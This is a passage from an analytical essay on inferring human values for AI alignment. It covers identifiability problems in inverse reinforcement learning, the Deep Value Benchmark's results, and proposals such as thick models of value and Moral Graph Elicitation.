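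If $\beta$ never changes, the first two rows differ only in the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. But people choose more carefully at some times than at others. Suppose that on weekday evenings, when she is tired, Maya also chooses a walk over television 88 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a constant $\beta$ will conclude that the difference in utility between the walk and television is the same as that between the boat and the shift. If $\beta$ is really 4 on Saturdays and 1 on weekday evenings, the difference between the walk and television is four times that between the boat and the shift.

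The third row reverses Maya's preferences. Researchers normally exclude it by assuming that $\beta$ isn't negative. That is surely right about most people most of the time, but Maya's choices can't confirm that it is right about her.

Developers of language models use the same kind of rule to learn from human comparisons. People see two answers to a question and pick the better one. A *reward model* then learns to score answers so that the differences between scores predict people's picks, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Combining many people's picks adds another ambiguity. If 88 out of 100 people pick answer $A$, all 100 may moderately prefer it, or 88 may strongly prefer $A$ while the other 12 strongly prefer $B$.

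### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called "degeneracy". In the simplest example, the reward is zero for everything, so whatever a person does is optimal. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

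That excludes the zero reward, but we may still infer the wrong one. Suppose Maya takes a bus to the boatyard. One reward function gives her 10 for being at the boatyard and −1 for the fare. Another gives her 9 for boarding the bus, −10 for getting off early and nothing for being at the boatyard. Under both functions, boarding is worth 9 more than staying at home, and staying on the bus is worth 10 more than getting off early. The two functions therefore predict the same choices at every step.

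Now suppose the bus no longer goes to the boatyard. Under the first function, Maya would lose 1 and gain nothing by boarding, so she should stay at home. Under the second, she should board as usual. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. An engineer who infers a driver's rewards from city traffic may therefore build a car that drives badly on country roads.

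More varied observations can solve this problem if we know how Maya's rewards lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know this. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes her biases and mistakes. The observer has to work out both from what she does.

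Any reward function can then fit Maya's behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces whatever she actually does. This would be true even if we knew exactly what she would do in every possible situation.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that some absurd accounts of Maya are about as simple as any account can be. In one, she wants nothing, and her planner makes her act as she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and always takes the largest immediate reward. This resembles the earlier trick of assigning a utility of 1 to every option a person picked.

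These accounts are short because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour, which every account that fits has to reproduce. A sensible account is probably longer, because it must also specify when and how far she falls short of what she wants. It would have to include many details like those from one experiment, in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that sensible accounts are longer as a conjecture and give only informal arguments for it.

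Simplicity doesn't help with reversed preferences either. For any account that fits Maya's behaviour, there is another in which all her rewards are reversed and her planner reverses them again before she acts. This second account fits her behaviour equally well and is only slightly longer. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore can't tell whether she is good at getting what she wants or equally good at getting the opposite.

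Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For example, most people who saw a man pull his hand out of a fire would assume he didn't want to burn it. The result therefore shows that behaviour and a preference for simple theories are not enough to infer what others want, but not that we can never know it.

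### A wrong model of the chooser

Inferring people's values from their behaviour requires an assumption about how they choose, and that assumption will probably be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors matter. They found that an observer who assumes a person always acts optimally can't be sure of finding the right reward function if that assumption is wrong in any way.

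The Boltzmann rule tolerates more error. If the observer wants to know only which behaviour would be best for Maya, he can use the rule safely as long as she takes the best action more often than any other, even if she doesn't otherwise follow the formula. If he wants to rank all the ways she could behave, she must follow the formula, though he can be wrong about the size of $\beta$.

Even the weaker condition fails in some important cases. Suppose Maya would prefer to read in the evenings, but most evenings she scrolls on her phone until bedtime. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule will infer that she prefers scrolling. The alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he expects to drink once inside would also mislead an observer who saw him only in bars.

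An observer can also misread someone's values by misjudging how much she discounts future money. Suppose Maya turns down \$110 in a year's time and takes \$100 today. If the observer thinks that waiting a year reduces the value of money to her by 5 per cent, he will expect the later payment to be worth \$104.50 to her. He may then infer that she likes something about the earlier payment besides the money. But if waiting actually reduces its value by 10 per cent, the later payment is worth only \$99 to her, and the delay alone explains her choice.

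Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to. Their 2022 results require the inferred reward to be exactly right about which behaviour is best, so they leave open whether small errors do much harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. According to the paper, better models of human behaviour are possible, but nobody could realistically build one free of error. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite a 2023 result that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error about how someone behaves can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors about her rewards.

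People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. They first assume only that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero as she learns. An observer can then learn to predict her favourite kind of film, but he may never learn how much she likes the others. Once she watches only thrillers, he can no longer tell from her choices whether she prefers comedies to westerns.

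If she follows the Boltzmann rule while her estimates of her own tastes improve, the observer can learn more. She will still choose both comedies and westerns at times, but she will choose the kind she likes better more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can use these frequencies to estimate how much she likes each kind. But to use their method, the observer needs the right value of $\beta$, which can't be inferred from her choices alone.

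### Love, reproach and the structure of values

Even if we solve these problems well enough to predict what someone will do in familiar circumstances, we may still not know why she does it. Susan Wolf visits her brother in hospital because she loves him. Another woman might also visit her brother every week, but only because her family would reproach her if she didn't.

Both women find the journey unpleasant, which we can count as −3. For the loving sister, comforting her brother is worth 5, so visiting is worth 2 and staying at home is worth 0. The other sister gets nothing from comforting him, so visiting is worth −3, but the reproaches make staying at home worth −5. For both women, visiting is better than staying at home by 2. If $\beta$ is 1, each visits 88 per cent of the time, so watching them for more ordinary weeks won't reveal any difference between them.

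One week, the hospital tells both families by mistake that it has cancelled visiting. Each sister learns that she can still go, and knows that nobody will blame her if she stays at home. The loving sister still has an 88 per cent chance of going, because nothing has changed for her. For the other sister, staying at home is now worth 0 and visiting is still worth −3, so her chance of going falls to about 5 per cent. An observer who had recorded only that both women prefer visiting to staying at home would have no reason to expect this difference.

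De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a utility function can't show that someone values one thing *because* she values another. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want to catch flu. We can assign numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but we can't tell from the numbers that she wants the first for the sake of the second.

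He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome $o$ from two parts:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values the outcome in itself. The impact terms measure how much she thinks $o$ changes the chances of the other outcomes she cares about, $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks the vaccine would reduce her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated in itself, the value of vaccination to her is (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6.

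An observer who sees Miriam get the vaccine might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself and give it 6 points. This fits her choice, but he would then expect her to get the vaccine even if she learned that she was immune to flu, and he would have no reason to expect her to avoid a coughing colleague. An observer who knew why she wanted the vaccine could predict that she would skip it if she knew she was immune, and that she would avoid the colleague.

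De Font-Reaulx thinks this structure explains how we can know what people want without having seen them choose. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy. If machines could reason this way, they could predict people's attitudes to new technologies or disasters for which there is no record of behaviour.

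This seems right about means and ends. But inverse reinforcement learning can also represent them, as de Font-Reaulx recognises, because its models can include what a person expects her actions to lead to. The difficulty is knowing which actions or outcomes to assign rewards to. If we observe Maya only while the bus goes to the boatyard, we can't tell whether she rides it to get there or because she likes riding the bus. A diagram with an arrow from the bus to the boatyard would correctly record that she rides it to get there, but we would still have to find that out.

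His proposal also covers only one way of valuing something because of something else. In Anderson's example, someone treasures an ugly gift because a friend gave it to her. Keeping it in a drawer doesn't make the friendship more likely to last, so its impact may be zero. We would then have to say that she values the gift in itself, although she would stop treasuring it if she came to despise her friend. Similarly, the loving sister visits for her brother's sake, but her brother isn't an outcome that her visit makes more likely. Including "he feels comforted" as an outcome will help us predict what she does, but we would still need to explain that she cares about his comfort because she cares about him.

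### The Deep Value Benchmark

Language models can now use a few of someone's earlier choices to predict what they will choose next. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these predictions follow the person's values or superficial features of what they chose. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. A good assistant would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while a bad one might recommend only family doctors.

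Ashkinaze and colleagues created such coincidences deliberately. They took eleven values, such as justice, avoiding harm and tradition, from the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and combined them with 20 pairs of superficial features, such as formal and informal forms of address. Following Frankfurt, they treated deep values as things people want to want, and shallow preferences as things they simply want. Human raters could usually tell the two apart.

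In each test, a language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always choose an AI legal assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and sends few updates. The last question swaps the update frequencies, so the assistant that avoids harm now sends few updates and the one that corrects past errors sends frequent updates. The language model predicts which one the user would choose. If it picks the assistant that avoids harm, it has followed the value rather than the update frequency.

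Each language model faced 12,000 tests, with ten final questions for each number of examples in each of 400 combinations of values, features and settings. A model guessing at random would have followed the value half of the time. On average, the nine models did so only 30 per cent of the time, and every one scored below 50 per cent. On a smaller set of tests, Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, or told them to go by the user's underlying values.

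| Language model | Standard question | Told to go by underlying values | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
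| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| All nine | 30% | 33% | 25% |

Seeing more of the user's choices made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same developer. The value itself mattered more, with the models following tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism, another of Schwartz's values, 42 per cent.

The user's earlier choices fit a liking for frequent updates just as well as a concern about harm, so neither prediction is clearly wrong, and the average doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70 per cent of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that differences between models may be more useful than the scores themselves. They ran human studies to check that the features seemed superficial and that the descriptions matched the intended values, but they didn't ask people to do the main task, so we don't know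 whether people would score much higher than 30 per cent.

Some of the questions may also favour the superficial feature. In one published example, the assistant meant to correct past errors looks for "potential communication errors", which sounds much like preventing harm. The difference between frequent and occasional updates is much easier to see than the difference between correcting errors and preventing harm.

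The results with explicit instructions are more worrying, because the models were told to go by values and still did so only a third of the time. Yet when Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which value a user held, the models predicted the matching choice 95 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people. The models could recognise a value in a description, but they seem to have had trouble inferring a user's value from a series of choices.

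All nine models are old by late-2026 standards, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be related to poor performance on other tests of abstraction, including the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The newest models have largely overcome that weakness. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 show OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scoring 98.5 per cent on the first set of puzzles and 95.8 per cent on the second. If weak abstraction caused the low scores, the newest models should do much better, at least when told to go by values. Without that instruction, a more capable model might still reasonably predict that the user wants frequent updates.

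### What richer data and assumptions can add

Defenders of these methods can say that hardly anyone proposes to infer values from behaviour alone. Economists have faced the same problem since the 1980s, when they began estimating people's preferences from series of decisions. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' methods and inverse reinforcement learning lead to nearly the same mathematics, including the Boltzmann rule, but the two fields interpret the randomness in people's choices differently. Economists usually assume that a person always takes the best option, and that her choices look random because an observer can't see everything she takes into account.

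One of the economists' solutions is to assume that they know the reward for one action in each situation, and to measure the other rewards against it. In a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, researchers assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on. This let them separate a reader's enjoyment of the current chapter from her hopes for later ones.

However, the assumption has to be true. Suppose an observer assumes that staying at home is worth 0 to both sisters, and so calculates that visiting is worth 2 to both. This fits their ordinary weeks perfectly, but it is wrong about the sister who fears reproach, for whom visiting is worth −3 and staying at home −5. When the hospital makes its mistake, he will wrongly expect her to visit as usual.

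Inferring values is safer when we observe people in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if we see someone act in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different consequences, we can work out her rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choices. The proof assumes we have the right model of how she chooses. The week of the hospital's mistake provides a second environment of this kind, because staying at home no longer leads to reproaches. But an observer who hasn't included reproaches among the things the sisters might care about will see one sister stop visiting without knowing why.

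In some field experiments, researchers have also estimated preferences from people who were not affected by a new policy, then correctly predicted how the policy would change the behaviour of those who were. This is much better evidence than a good fit to past choices, because the predictions could have been wrong. It shows that the researchers had identified enough of people's motives to predict the effects of that policy, though the effects of another policy might depend on motives they had missed.

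By contrast, Schwarzer and colleagues infer rewards without having to describe how people choose. They collect examples of behaviour in tasks where the reward is known, and train a program to predict the reward from the behaviour. The program can learn from clumsy attempts or gestures, as long as they are related to the goal in some regular way. The method came close to the highest possible score on an earlier test of inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when these were very poor.

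Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it is given, provided that people later behave as they did in the training examples. The known rewards supply the information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed is missing from behaviour. They are easy to obtain when a researcher can tell someone to move a block to a certain place. To train a program to distinguish love from fear of reproach, we would need examples of people whose reasons we already knew. Asking the sisters why they visit would probably help, but the one who fears reproach has an obvious motive for saying she goes out of love.

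## Proposals to give AI systems people's reasons as well as their preferences

Suppose Maya has an AI assistant that plans her weekends. It has learned from her past choices that she ranks going to the boatyard above working an overtime shift, and the shift above resting. Then her brother falls ill and releases her from her promise to help. If the promise was her only reason for going to the boatyard, she will now want the shift. If she goes for her father's sake, she will still want to go. The assistant can't tell from her ranking which day to plan, but it could if it knew her reason.

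Some researchers want developers to represent such reasons directly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach to alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in line with human values. They attribute four claims to it:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
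2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To be aligned with one person, an AI system should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. To be aligned with many people, it should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these as a cluster of views and think that most alignment work assumes at least two of them. For instance, developers who use reward models assume the first and usually the fourth.

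### What is wrong with the four claims

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the first claim has been very successful in economics, but they object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a theory that starts with preferences leaves out how they are formed. Hausman could agree with this, and Dietrich and List's theory already derives preferences from the properties that motivate a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that AI systems should learn the concepts people use to evaluate their options, such as loyalty or cruelty. Philosophers call these concepts *thick* because they both describe and judge an act.

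They object to the second claim partly because they think a rational person's preferences can have gaps, as Ana's do. They also point out that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones.

The third claim faces a problem when preferences change. Maya ranked the shift first on Thursday and the boat first on Friday, so an assistant that tries to satisfy her preferences has to decide which ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it should instead act as a good assistant would, and that a system with a narrower job should meet the standards of that job. They would still let developers learn a reward function for narrow tasks in which people will trade one value against another. Choosing a driving route seems to be one such task.

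Against the fourth claim, they argue that developers often combine judgements that answer different questions. Someone who picks the less offensive of two answers may be applying a rule about offensiveness, and might prefer the other answer overall. They propose that the people a system affects should negotiate the standards for its role, so that different systems could follow different standards.

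Standards for a role have an advantage, since a librarian can serve readers well without knowing everything they value. But people disagree about what a good assistant does. On Thursday one assistant might simply book the shift, while another might first remind Maya about the boat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim a decisive argument for any of their conclusions, and present the paper as a research agenda.

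### Why not just write the values down?

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop the agenda further. They object that a preference ranking doesn't separate values from other influences on choice, such as pressure from family. A ranking also leaves out the reasons people give each other when they disagree. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want to limit harmful speech to protect people's dignity. If we record only that the groups rank free speech and moderation differently, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

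Developers can avoid rankings by writing values in plain language, and several now do. Edelman and colleagues think this approach also fails, because a short text doesn't determine how to apply it. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the ideas might do a bit of both. If the developer adds "be safe" after an accident, nobody can be sure how the model will combine the two instructions. People who contribute to such texts also tend to submit political slogans, which may express a considered view or only loyalty to a side.

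In place of both, Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which record what a value is about and how people justify it. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. They describe four ways to add structure:

1. *Limit what can count as a value.* A developer might accept only considerations that a person regards as part of living well. "Acquiring wealth" would then usually fail, because people mostly want wealth for the sake of other things.
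2. *Require a connection to practice.* A rule might count as a norm only if a community actually accepts it, and a consideration might count as a value only if people have used it to justify what they do.
3. *Check what the value or norm does for people.* Honesty is useful to many different people at many different times, unlike a passing fashion. A norm might have to be one that people with conflicting interests could justify to each other.
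4. *Require improvement.* A new value might have to correct a mistake in an old one or reconcile two that conflict. Respect for the person you are talking to, for example, can explain when to put honesty before tact.

These are general strategies, and each leaves a lot to decide. One research team has tried to put the first and fourth into practice.

### From an interview to a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a method they call Moral Graph Elicitation, which begins with a question someone might ask a chatbot. Participants in their trial chose one of three examples: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

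GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then interviews each participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People often begin with a rule or a slogan. GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

GPT-4 uses the interview to write a *values card*, which lists what the participant attends to when making this sort of choice. The card should leave out anything that matters only as a means. If you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend in, you look for one that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the quiet belongs on a card, because intimacy is part of what you value in the friendship. The format also distinguishes values that share a name. For one person, honesty may mean watching for doubts about her own claims, while for another it may mean noticing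 how a listener could misunderstand her.

GPT-4 merges cards that direct attention to the same things, then writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one story, a person who believed in discipline realises that its purpose was to give people a sense of achievement, and that curiosity does this better. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the person in each became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This can happen because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with something else.

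When most participants agree that a change was wise, it becomes an arrow in the *moral graph*, labelled with the context in which it applies. Klingefjord and colleagues find the best values for each context using PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value scores well if it improves on other values that score well.

A small example shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose participants judge value $A$ wiser than each of five others, and value $D$ wiser than $A$. In a common version of PageRank, every value starts with 0.15 points, and each value passes 85 per cent of its score along its arrow. The scores are then

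$$A = 0.15 + 0.85 \times (5 \times 0.15) \approx 0.79, \qquad D = 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.79 \approx 0.82.$$

$D$ wins although it beats only one value directly, while $A$ beats five. This makes sense if being wiser is transitive, so that $D$ also improves on everything $A$ improves on. Klingefjord and colleagues assume this and say it needs more research. If the assumption is wrong, a single mistaken judgement about $D$ and $A$ could rank the wrong value first.

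### What the trial found

OpenAI funded the trial, which the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* first reported. The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle.

Afterwards, 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, in which participants wrote short statements and voted on one another's. Moral Graph Elicitation got better ratings on every legitimacy question they compared.

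One aim was to let relevant experience count without choosing experts in advance. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly when they only counted votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

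The evidence that values carry over to new situations is weaker. Participants approved of values from other scenarios as often as values from their own, about 38 per cent of the time. But a program had selected these values for their similarity to the participants' own, which filtered out many that might have seemed irrelevant.

High satisfaction doesn't show that the cards are accurate either. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder, and the interviewer eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. She still refused after the interviewer assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. Finally she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a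 success because it got past her opening slogan to something more personal. But the card in the published transcript leaves out her condition, even though she had stated the belief behind it three times and the study's purpose was to build a shared guide for AI systems.

The cards may also be hard for a machine to use. The curiosity card includes moments when the user's eyes light up, which a text-only chatbot can't see. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ.

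To train a model, they suggest finding the context of each message, looking up the highest-ranked card for that context, and having people or another model rate possible answers against the card. Another option is to turn the graph into ranked pairs and train a reward model on them. Either way, developers would still train the model to maximise a score, but they would change what the score is based on.

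### How far practice has moved

In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger graph and didn't know whether users would prefer it. *Full-Stack Alignment* uses the 2024 trial as its main example and reports no results from such a model. Edelman and colleagues list "few existing implementations" among the problems with thick models and describe the field as mostly theoretical. They respond that early projects show the idea can work and that it now needs a coordinated research programme. This is a reasonable case for funding research, but it gives developers little reason to switch methods yet.

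Others are trying to add values to the existing methods. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of named values for a particular setting. Its algorithms learn a separate reward for each value, and then how much weight each person gives it. A person's total reward is the weighted sum, as in multi-attribute utility theory. An observer could then explain a driver's route by her concern for safety, and not just by a score. But if the safe roads are usually also the quick ones, the observer can't tell from her choices which she cares about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithms in two simulations, one of firefighters and one inspired by Shanghai's road network, and report that correlations of this kind made learning harder in the second.

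In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. Only 3 per cent gave what the reviewers considered a thick description of values.

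These figures probably exaggerate how preferentist the whole field is. Smart and colleagues looked for papers that cited at least one of four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the sample also misses much of the recent work. The finding about preferences is much more reliable than the one about whether accounts of values were thick or thin. Pairs of reviewers agreed about 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences and 84 per cent on whether it used utility maximisation, but only 53 per cent on whether its account of values was thick or thin.

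Companies' published documents go further than these papers suggest. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under it, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treat people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section explains how models should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what someone wants.

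This goes beyond satisfying whatever preference a person has just expressed, but it isn't a thick model in Edelman and colleagues' sense. They had listed an earlier version of the Spec as an example of values written as text. The new version adds some structure, since it explains its principles and has rules for deciding between conflicting instructions, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, which is close to Edelman and colleagues' objection to plain text. OpenAI also doesn't think its current models fully reflect the Spec and is looking for new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

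### Can people report their reasons?

Asking people for their reasons helps only if they know them and are willing to share them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick intuitions drive most moral judgements and conscious reasoning plays a smaller part. If he is right, people may give interviewers reasons that they made up afterwards. The sister who visits the hospital to avoid reproach might sincerely believe that she goes out of love.

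Klingefjord and colleagues reply that it is harder to invent a pattern of attention than a slogan. Someone who has often comforted sick people knows what to look for, while someone who has only heard that compassion is good may not. They claim only that this helps with well-meaning people who repeat slogans, not that it prevents deliberate deception. As evidence, they report that participants who began with ideological answers felt just as well represented as the others, but people can also feel very well represented by a flattering rationalisation.

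Predicting what people do would provide better evidence. A researcher could ask both sisters what they attend to when deciding whether to visit, then see who still goes in the week of the hospital's mistake. If the cards predicted this better than the sisters' past visits did, that would be a good reason to trust the cards. Researchers could then use interviews and behaviour to correct each other, which seems more promising than relying on either alone.

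Accuracy about motives may matter less for some purposes. If the second sister says she wants love to be her reason for visiting, her assistant could reasonably help her change, even though love isn't her reason now. But the assistant shouldn't predict her behaviour as if she had already changed.

GPT-4 can also influence the answers, because it both asks the questions and writes the stories, which it designs to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a story in which a person moves from discipline to curiosity, and others an equally good story in which she does the reverse. If most people in both groups think she became wiser, the arrows depend more on GPT-4's writing than on what people value.

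### Who decides what counts as a value?

If a method leaves out slogans, addictions and mere means, someone has to decide what counts as each. Edelman and colleagues reply that they limit only the form of values and leave the content to each person. They add that preference methods aren't neutral either. Nobody can ask about every possible comparison, so a researcher who wants to know whether someone has integrity needs some idea of what integrity is before choosing the questions.

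The second reply is good, but the first claims too much, because a form can exclude some content. A religious believer may think that God's command binds her whatever she pays attention to, and that attending to the right things is no substitute for obeying. Similarly, Maya may think she should keep her promise simply because she made it. A card that lists what each of them notices when deciding would not capture either reason. Edelman and colleagues treat norms separately from values, so their theory has a place for promises, but Klingefjord and colleagues' cards have no separate place for them.

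People may also hold bad values sincerely. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone trying to align AI must consider whether natural selection has shaped some human values in ways that discredit them. A tendency to favour one's own group might be an example. They think humanity's moral record makes it risky to align AI with human preferences, but that the alternative isn't obvious. The same worry applies to aligning AI with human values. As with Anderson's test, a moral graph built only by the white residents of a segregated town might endorse their racism.

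Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method is limited by the wisdom of the people who take part. They hope people will recognise wiser values when they see them, as participants in the trial seemed to, but admit that they can't tell from an American sample whether this would work in Nigeria or China. For conflicts that no wiser value can resolve, they suggest voting or giving people different models.

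### Would better preferences be enough?

A defender of preferences may say that refining them would bring the same benefits. Economists and philosophers have proposed counting only "laundered" preferences, the ones a person would have if she were well informed and free of bias, or including *second-order* preferences about which preferences to have. If Maya scrolls on her phone every evening but wishes she wanted to read, we can explain what is wrong by her second-order preference, without a new theory of value.

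Edelman and colleagues answer that these refinements depend on judgements from outside the theory of preference, such as what counts as a bias or as being well informed. They also think such methods mostly remove bad preferences and don't explain the ones that remain.

OpenAI's Spec raises a practical problem for laundered preferences. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. The same warning applies to a model that has inferred her deeper values. An explicit card at least gives her something to read and correct, as long as the interviewer takes her corrections into account.

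Second-order preferences are harder to dismiss, because the moral graph looks like a collection of them. Each arrow records that people would want someone to choose by one value rather than another in a certain context. Klingefjord and colleagues can say that a judgement about wisdom, unlike a preference, needs a reason. But the arrow stores only the two values and the context, and the reason stays in the story GPT-4 wrote.

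The cards contain more than that. Suppose Maya's assistant were told only that she would rather be moved by loyalty than by money. After her brother released her from her promise, it still couldn't determine whether to plan for the boat or the shift, because it wouldn't have been told whom she was being loyal to. A defender could add a preference for being moved by loyalty to her father. The assistant would then plan Saturday correctly, but it would do so because the description of her preference now included her reason.
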